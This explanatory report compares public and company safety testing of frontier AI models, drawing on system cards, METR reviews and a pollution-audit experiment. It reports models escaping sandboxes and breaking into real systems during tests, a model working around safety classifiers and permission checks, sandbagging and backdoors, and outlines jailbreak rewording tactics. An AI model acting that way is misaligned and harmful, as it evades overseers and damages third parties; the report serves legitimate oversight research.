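# Government-funded AI evaluation and voluntary industry self-assessment: what the comparison shows about safety testing

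## Who tests frontier AI models, and under what arrangements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance across a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and test them for dangers before release, for instance whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies choose which results to publish in a system card, the report released with a new model.

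At first, AI companies did most of the testing of frontier models themselves. Since November 2023, governments have paid for some of it too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre best known as CAISI run their own tests, mostly on models that the companies agree to give them access to. How much these tests add is open to question, since the companies know their models better and can test them first.

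### What a safety test asks

A safety test asks one of three questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on the next.

To test what a model can do, an evaluator might build a practice computer network, hide a file on one of its machines, and instruct the model to fetch it. The evaluator repeats this on fifty networks of rising difficulty and counts the successes. If last year's model managed ten and this year's manages thirty, the newer model is better at something that matters to attackers, whatever the company intended it for. A count means little on its own, so evaluators compare models. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download) perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap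 was six to ten months.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones. To test these safeguards, an evaluator might choose a request the model should refuse, such as one for help making a toxic gas, and check that it refuses the plain version. The evaluator then rewords the request as a scene in a novel, puts it as an exam question, translates it into another language, or splits it into twenty innocent-looking pieces. If the eighty-third attempt gets a usable answer, the safeguard has failed against anyone willing to try that many times, so the amount of effort required is a more useful result than a pass or a fail. Refusals also interfere with measuring capability, because a model that declines to answer scores zero on a test of what it knows. Evaluators who want to measure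 ability need a version with the safeguards turned down or off.

What a model does unasked matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of one that books a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Older tests looked only at the end result, so an agent that booked the right flight passed even if it had made a serious mistake along the way, such as cancelling another trip to free up the money. Evaluators can find such a mistake only by reading the whole record of the agent's steps.

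*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two cases, both of which came to light in July 2026, in which AI models broke into real systems during testing. An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the live internet. The testers had asked the models to hack, but not to attack these victims. The companies controlled both sets of tests, so the testing itself had caused harm.

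### Four arrangements

The same test can mean different things depending on who is responsible for it. There are four arrangements for testing frontier AI models, and they differ in who makes each decision.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-assessment | The company | The company | The company | The company, usually in its system card |
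| Contractor or non-profit at the company's invitation (METR, Apollo Research) | The evaluator and the company, by contract | The evaluator | The company or the evaluator's own funders, depending on the deal | Either or both, within the contract |
| Public evaluator by voluntary agreement (UK AISI, CAISI) | The evaluator, within what the company lends | The evaluator | The taxpayer | The evaluator, the company, both or neither |
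| Public evaluator with legal powers (the EU's AI Office) | The AI Office | The AI Office, or experts whom the European Commission appoints | The taxpayer | The Commission, at its discretion |

The problem with the top row is that developers judge their own safety. They told a House of Commons committee in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the evidence summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies throughout the table. A company has the inside access that a good test needs but lacks credibility because it wants to sell the product, while an outsider may have the credibility but too little access to find anything.

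Inviting an outsider in is one way to get some of both. METR, a non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete; Apollo Research specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. Such evaluators usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and according to Brundage and colleagues the developer can do much to shape the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and urge a search for ways of paying them that leave them less dependent on the companies they assess. (Some of the paper's many authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know these contracts at first hand, and they also have an interest in there being more of them.)

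In a newer arrangement, companies invite outside experts in for an extended period and give them employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* refers to this as embedded evaluation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can still limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

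Public evaluators working under voluntary agreements also need companies' permission to test their models. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. However, no AI company funds UK AISI, so a company can refuse it access but cannot threaten its income.

Only the arrangement in the table's bottom row removes that option. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider obeys the law, if written information has not settled the matter, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission may demand access and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but the article does not require the findings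 to be published. To assess an expert's independence, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider any contract between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months before making an appointment. This could raise questions about evaluators in the table's second row who have relied on company invitations.

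The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office first used them to request information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. An evaluation by the AI Office itself may follow. Most of the evidence on what public testing achieves therefore comes from evaluators who had to ask developers for access.

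Whether testing is government-funded is separate from whether it is mandatory. UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded but cannot compel companies to do anything. The EU's AI Office has both public funding and the power to compel companies. Private evaluators could also carry out mandatory tests. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes nothing in the plan that would reserve this work for a public body. The plan has no draft legislation yet.

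UK AISI does not approve or ban models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, states that it is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. This was still the position in 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when government and company assessments differ. A company's report that UK AISI tested its model therefore does not mean that the institute certified the model as safe.

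### How the public evaluators began

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 2 November it launched the AI Safety Institute, turning an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

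The founding document gave four reasons for public testing. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. An evaluator outside the market would be free of commercial pressure. Finally, tests that touch on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. This last reason is the hardest for a company to answer, because even if it hires excellent chemists, it still lacks access to a state's secrets about weapons.

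The institute's early priorities included the three questions above, under the headings of dual-use capabilities, system safety and security, and loss of control. A fourth heading, societal impacts, included bias and psychological harm. In 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. It is part of the government's science department, has more than 100 technical staff, and tests models both before and after release. It shares its findings with the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

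The American counterpart followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and that it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

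In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which included leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examining foreign AI systems for back doors. CAISI would also serve as the industry's main point of contact in government and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad, two duties that are in tension with finding faults in the industry's products.

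On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the companies may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. The department had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the centre's new directives, Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In autumn 2026 the centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

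### What would count as added value

A tally of 40 evaluations measures activity. A public test adds to the company's own testing only if it reveals something the company missed, corrects something the company claimed, or provides confirmation that outsiders have reason to trust.

Some evidence suggests that government testers find flaws that companies miss. Brundage and colleagues say that UK AISI and CAISI identified safety issues before release, which developers then fixed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. These accounts don't establish how many of the flaws the companies' own testers would have caught soon afterward. The best evidence would be a flaw that government testers found after the company had finished its own testing.

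A public evaluator can correct a company's claim about its model only if the claim is precise enough to be wrong. If a company reports in a system card that its model is below a certain level of hacking ability, an evaluator can show that the claim is wrong by giving the same model more time or better tools and getting it above that level. An evaluator can also show that a company has overstated what its model can do. In both cases, the company and the evaluator must have tested the same version, or their results may differ only because they tested different models.

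Confirmation looks like the least of the three, and its worth depends on how likely the evaluator was to notice a false claim. In an invented example, outsiders think a company's claim about its model is 80% likely to be true, and a public evaluator who never disputes true claims checks it and agrees. If the evaluator would have caught a false claim three times in four, the probability rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25), or about 94%. If the evaluator had only a weekend and a restricted version of the model, and would have caught a false claim one time in ten, the probability rises only to about 82%, and outsiders have learned almost nothing. Outsiders also need to know that the test took place, because otherwise they can't distinguish an unpublished contradiction from a test that was never run.

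## How a company tests its own model, and where that goes wrong

Most safety testing of a frontier model happens inside the company that built it. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. The two are a single model released under two names, with stricter and looser safeguards. Three weeks later, on 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with its own card. The testing of Opus 5.5 shows how self-assessment works and how much of it an outsider can check.

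### From threshold to system card

The procedure starts with a safety framework, a company's published rules on which capability levels require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Another threshold, for AI research and development (AI R&D), concerns models that greatly speed up the development of their successors.

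Staff then choose tests to stand for each threshold. They can't test CB-2 directly, because that would mean developing a new weapon. For Mythos 5.1, they combined evaluations run by people with automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered viral shells would still package their genetic material. Plenty of harmless biology requires the same skills, so someone has to judge how much a good score matters for weapons. The tests also become outdated as models improve. MCNAIR reviewed how Anthropic reached its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. The newest automated CB-2 evaluation it knew of was the RNA design task, which it traced to the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model.

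The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, time and computing power. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Staff then compare the results with the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reached this conclusion by comparing Opus 5.5 with an older model, Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short of CB-2. Across the whole set of tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the older model. But Anthropic had held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so its conclusion about Opus 5.5 can't be much more certain.

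On AI R&D, Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 and still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, but AI's contribution is hard to isolate. In an invented example, a company's research output rises by a factor of 2.4 in a year in which it also hires people and buys chips. If the extra people and chips alone would have raised output by a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6 (2.4 / 1.5), which is less than a doubling. If they would have raised it by a factor of only 1.2, AI accounts for a factor of 2.0, which is a doubling. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, and only the company has the records needed to estimate it.

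Executives then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. Internal results can also stop a release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Finally, the company uses the system card to report what it did.

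An outside reader can check some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The framework sets a threshold | The wording, and how it has changed | Why the company drew the line there |
| Staff choose tests | The tests described in the card | Which tests they tried and left out |
| Staff elicit the model's abilities | Which version they say they tested | How hard they tried |
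| Staff compare results with the threshold | The published scores and reasoning | The full records, and how staff weighed mixed results |
| Executives decide | Whether the model came out, and with which safeguards | Who objected, and why |
| The system card reports | Consistency with earlier cards, and later corrections | What the company withheld |

Outsiders can run the released version of a model, but only with its safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

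Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organizations that Anthropic brought in for the model, METR and Frontier Design, and the card describes the external findings on AI R&D as consistent with the company's own determination. That description is accurate, but it may suggest more than the findings support. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days through an API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) and used five tasks for its capability testing. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR says it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

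The tables of contents of both the Mythos 5.1 card and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also list a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. A model may well catch errors in a long technical document, but a review by one the company trained can't make the assessment independent.

### What the company can do better than anyone else

It would be a mistake to conclude that outsiders should simply take over, because some dangers are visible only from the inside.

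The Mythos 5.1 card describes how Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and reviewed training data for signs that the model was reasoning about how it would be graded. Anthropic could also test snapshots from different stages of training, which let it look for problems before there was a finished product to delay. Outside evaluators usually have to infer what is happening inside a model from its outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) cites evidence that evaluators who can see a model's internal activity get more robust results from attacking it than those who can only send it queries.

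Companies can also monitor how their own staff use a model at work. Anthropic did this and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 completions, an evaluator needs about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An outside evaluator with a few days and a limited allowance may never see it, however good their test is.

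Computing power also helps companies test their own models. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit puts its models through thousands of simulated scenarios, and for Opus 5.5 the company broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Familiarity with the product is another advantage. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness, the software that lets a model work as a coding agent, while OpenAI's own testers could ask the people who wrote the software.

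Companies also publish unfavorable results about their own models. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the company also acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

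### Where the procedure breaks down

This knowledge is useful only if the company's tests lead to an honest answer, and each step of testing gives the company some room to avoid one without anyone lying.

When a test result is inconclusive, the company has to judge for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a covert influence operation against simulated people. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with Tier 2, one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be told apart, and because its targets were simulated rather than human. Both reasons are sensible, but the targets were already simulated when the test was designed. If that is enough to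 set aside a high score, no score on this test could have settled that the model had crossed the threshold. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 card included the same kind of evaluation and reported that the new model's helpful-only version was slightly less capable than that of Mythos 5.1.

The tests for autonomy have a similar problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July 2026 card for the predecessor of Opus 5.5, the blogger thezvi complains that these evaluations are "fully saturated and they're going on vibes". This is harsh but roughly accurate. Once every recent model passes a test, staff have to use surveys, internal productivity figures and their own experience of working with the newest model to judge whether it is dangerous. These may be good evidence, but they are much harder for outsiders to challenge than a score.

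Judging a new model by its resemblance to the last one can also hide a large gain made in small steps. In July, Anthropic found the AI R&D capabilities of Opus 5 comparable to those of Mythos 5. In September, it found those of Opus 5.5 at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. If each of five successive models were 5% better than the one used for comparison, the total gain would be 28%, though each step would have looked small. Comparing every new model with the threshold guards against this, provided the tests are hard enough to measure further improvement.

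METR has examined one of these judgements in detail. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. METR's original review (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR also published an updated review, which separately assesses the information provided for the major claims, the rigour of the analysis, and whether METR agrees. The separation is useful because a company can be right about its model and still give the public poor reasons to believe it. For both reviews, METR used some non-public evidence and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

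Companies sometimes revise their assessments of their own models to be less favourable. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the risk that the model itself would act harmfully, as very low. By the time of the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September, it rated the risk for its models as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for the change, but it was prompted by something going wrong during testing rather than by any of the tests designed to measure alignment.

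**Weak elicitation.** Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may be the tester's fault. In the biology evaluations of Opus 5, Anthropic attributed the model's shortcomings partly to unproductive checking of its own work and a poor sense of how much a task required. By thezvi's account, the model idled for eight hours in one 24-hour study that cost $10,000. Thezvi objects that any sensible user would step in, change the instructions or try again, perhaps with the model set to put in less effort, and that what matters for safety is how much a capable user could get out of it.

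This is one critic's argument from the published card, and repeating the study with better instructions might have produced the same result. But the argument also matters for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's case against CB-2 rests on weaknesses that the model shares with Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses are reassuring if they would persist however well the model was prompted, but not if a week of better prompting would remove them, because then they only reflect how staff ran the test. A company that wants to release a model has little reason to do that extra week of work.

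**Short testing windows.** Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, its results for Mythos 5.1 come from the model's final snapshots. Those are the right version to test, but they exist only at the end of training, close to launch. The time pressure affects outside testers most. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which was better but still short, and that model was released only three weeks after the previous one.

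Evaluators need time because they rarely get a test right at the first attempt. With more time, they can fix bugs, repeat runs and build tests suited to the particular model. Charnock and colleagues expect this to make evaluators less likely to miss dangerous abilities or exaggerate harmless ones. They also acknowledge that longer evaluations take up company staff time and can interfere with the release schedule. The company, which loses sales if the launch slips, decides how to settle that conflict.

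A company's reports on its own model can be late or contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was out by 6 February 2026, when the company made its first corrections. According to the card's changelog, the sabotage risk report for the same model, which the card now links to, followed on 10 February. The four-day gap is minor, but anyone who read the card in that time lacked an important part of the safety case.

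On the same day, Anthropic corrected its description of one of its own commitments. The card had referred to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but the original commitment covered "all future frontier models". The word "frontier" determines whether a smaller or more specialised model is covered. Both cards were public, so any patient reader could have found the mistake.

Readers cannot detect other mistakes, however carefully they read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 at first reported that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, when it had actually trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. Anthropic corrected the statement in November 2025 and replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. ARC-AGI-1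 measures capability, not safety, and Anthropic fixed the error itself. But nobody outside the company had the training records, so if Anthropic hadn't noticed the error, the false statement would probably still be there.

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), judges its own compliance, and can change the policy. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a rule depends on what rivals do as well as on how dangerous the model is, and the company that built the model assesses both.

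More changes followed within months. The August *Risk Report* lists updates to the thresholds for automating AI R&D and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, and to the scope of redactions and the governance of the reports. Opus 5.5, released the following month, did not cross either threshold.

A company can change a threshold without lowering it. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. In September it reported on a threshold of sustained 2× acceleration, which is easier to hold a company to because it is a number. Models improve so quickly that a framework that never changed would soon be useless. But "not crossed" in one card and "not crossed" in the next may refer to different thresholds. Readers who want to know whether models are getting closer to danger first have to check whether the threshold changed,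 and the company did not need anyone outside it to approve the change.

### What happened when pollution auditors changed paymasters

These cases show where a company has room to favour itself, but not how much its incentives change the results. Nobody has tested that by randomly assigning half of a set of frontier models to independent testers, though economists have run this kind of experiment on factories.

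In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The protections were strict on paper. Auditing teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose the right to work.

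In practice the system barely worked. Control plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and auditors and plants claimed that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then about $200 to $300). For most plants this was less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, which implies that some auditors weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. In each region they randomly selected half the plants for a treatment with four parts:

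- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

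Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies also made unannounced visits to a random sample of the other plants. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

Auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported pollution that was, on average, 0.30 standard deviations lower than the repeat measurements. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which allows comparison across different pollutants.) About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying with the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result.

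Under the new system, auditors' readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the repeat measurements, which closed half to seven-tenths of the gap. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their client.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. When Duflo and colleagues surveyed all the plants about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

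This is strong evidence that testers' incentives can change what they report, but it only partly applies to AI. The experiment compared auditors whom the plants chose and paid with auditors whom someone else assigned and paid, and no plant tested itself. A company that tests its own model has an even more direct interest in the result than a hired auditor, so a bias in the same direction would not be surprising. The size of the bias could differ, though, because many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have skipped measurements altogether, while Anthropic runs extensive tests and publishes some results that make it look bad.

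Private evaluators of AI models don't fit neatly into the comparison either. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. Like UK AISI, it has no fee at risk, but a company could withdraw its access. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models by DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights were public, so METR didn't need the developers to give it access.

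The Gujarat experiment is also hard to use as an argument for public testing because Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts of the treatment together, so it can't separate their effects. Other evidence in the study suggests that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect. UK AISI and CAISI have the central funding but lack the compulsory assignment, which may have mattered most because a plant in the treatment group could not dismiss an auditor who brought bad news.

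The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy. Pollution is a physical quantity, so a second team with the right instruments can measure it at the same place a fortnight later. There is no comparable measurement for "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels of assurance in their scheme not yet technically feasible. The highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. A second team could still check narrower claims, such as a model's score on a particular set of tasks, but the company would have to provide the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed, and the same tools and computing budget.

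## What an evaluator is given, and what that lets it find

When outside evaluators test an unreleased model, it normally stays on the company's servers, and they send requests and receive responses through an API. The company decides which version of the model they test, whether its safeguards are on, how many requests they can send per hour, and when their access ends. Charnock and colleagues group such conditions into access to the model, information about it, and time. Each affects which questions evaluators can answer.

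### Whether the safeguards are on

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 30% of attempts but refuses 80% of requests to try. A tester with the ordinary version sees it succeed in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of runs. A weaker model that never refuses and succeeds 6% of the time would get the same score, as would a stronger one that refuses 90% of requests and succeeds in 60% of the rest. From the score alone, the tester cannot tell inability from refusal, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call "refusal contamination".

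An attacker who gets past the refusals has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If the true success rate per attempt were 6%, the chance over ten attempts would be 46%.

The tester could try to exclude the refusals. With 50 runs, that leaves about ten attempts, three of them successful, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Fifty attempts with 15 successes would narrow the range to about 18% to 45%. The ten attempts are also a skewed sample, because a model tends to refuse the requests that look most dangerous. Some refusals are also hard to recognize, because a model may give a vague answer or stop halfway.

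To keep safeguards from blocking an evaluator's tests, a company has to switch off the classifiers and also supply a helpful-only version of the model, because the original learned to refuse in training. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

An evaluator that isn't given a version of the model without safeguards has to break the safeguards before it can measure the abilities they block. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, lists breaking safeguards among its methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Doing so takes up testing time, and a prompt convoluted enough to get past the refusals may also make the model worse at the task.

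Evaluators also need the ordinary version, because it is the one the public will use. But a company that publishes only the results with safeguards on can make its model look safer than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

### How far inside the model the evaluator can see

With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model has a backdoor, so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a particular phrase, the evaluator has to guess the phrase. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors of this kind and jailbreaks.

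Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model puts a 62% probability on the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester who sees only the answers has to estimate that figure by asking repeatedly, and after 25 tries the estimate still has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. With log-probabilities, the tester can get the 62% from a single query. This works well for short answers, but a two-hour hacking task has no single probability to read off.

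Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. Evaluators train the model further on their own examples to find out what it could do if someone adapted it. This gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities than prompting does. It is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model or anyone will be able to download its weights.

With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), and look for internal patterns associated with lying or with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A low score cannot show whether a model is hiding an ability, but white-box methods offer a way to investigate. The evidence for these methods comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that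 had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Any estimate of how much this access would add to a test of a frontier model is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguard classifiers, details of how the safeguards worked, known vulnerabilities and the scores that the classifiers assigned. An attacker without the scores learns only that a request failed, but a tester who has them might see that one rewording lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.71 and the next to 0.55, and keep going in that direction. This access lets an evaluator find weaknesses in days that an outsider might need months to find, so the time the evaluator took is a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

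### The model's reasoning, and which model it is

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model fails a chemistry task, its score is the same whether it lacked knowledge of the reaction, deliberately withheld the answer, or had identified the task as a likely test, but its chain of thought may show which of these happened.

Apollo Research faced this difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had for less than a week. The model deceived at low rates, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company's full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell good behaviour from evaluation awareness. Reasoning text would also help if it reflects how the model reaches its answers, which the developer knows more about than an outsider does.

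In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely saw a model's chain of thought. Where companies had shared it in pilots, they sometimes supplied fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind every answer. A few examples can show that a model's reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, but not how often. A company may also share a summary instead of the raw text, and a summary can leave out the sentence the evaluator needed.

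Experts disagree on what to call access to a model's raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. The term "black-box testing" in a system card therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluators could read the model's reasoning.

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Companies keep training a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator that starts early receives a checkpoint, a version saved partway through. Later training can add abilities, which makes a reassuring result out of date before it is published, or refusals, which may make an alarming result out of date. An evaluator that waits for the final version avoids this problem but has less time to test. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even within the 20 business days before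 release. Testing a series of checkpoints shows how an ability grew during training and whether it was still growing at the end.

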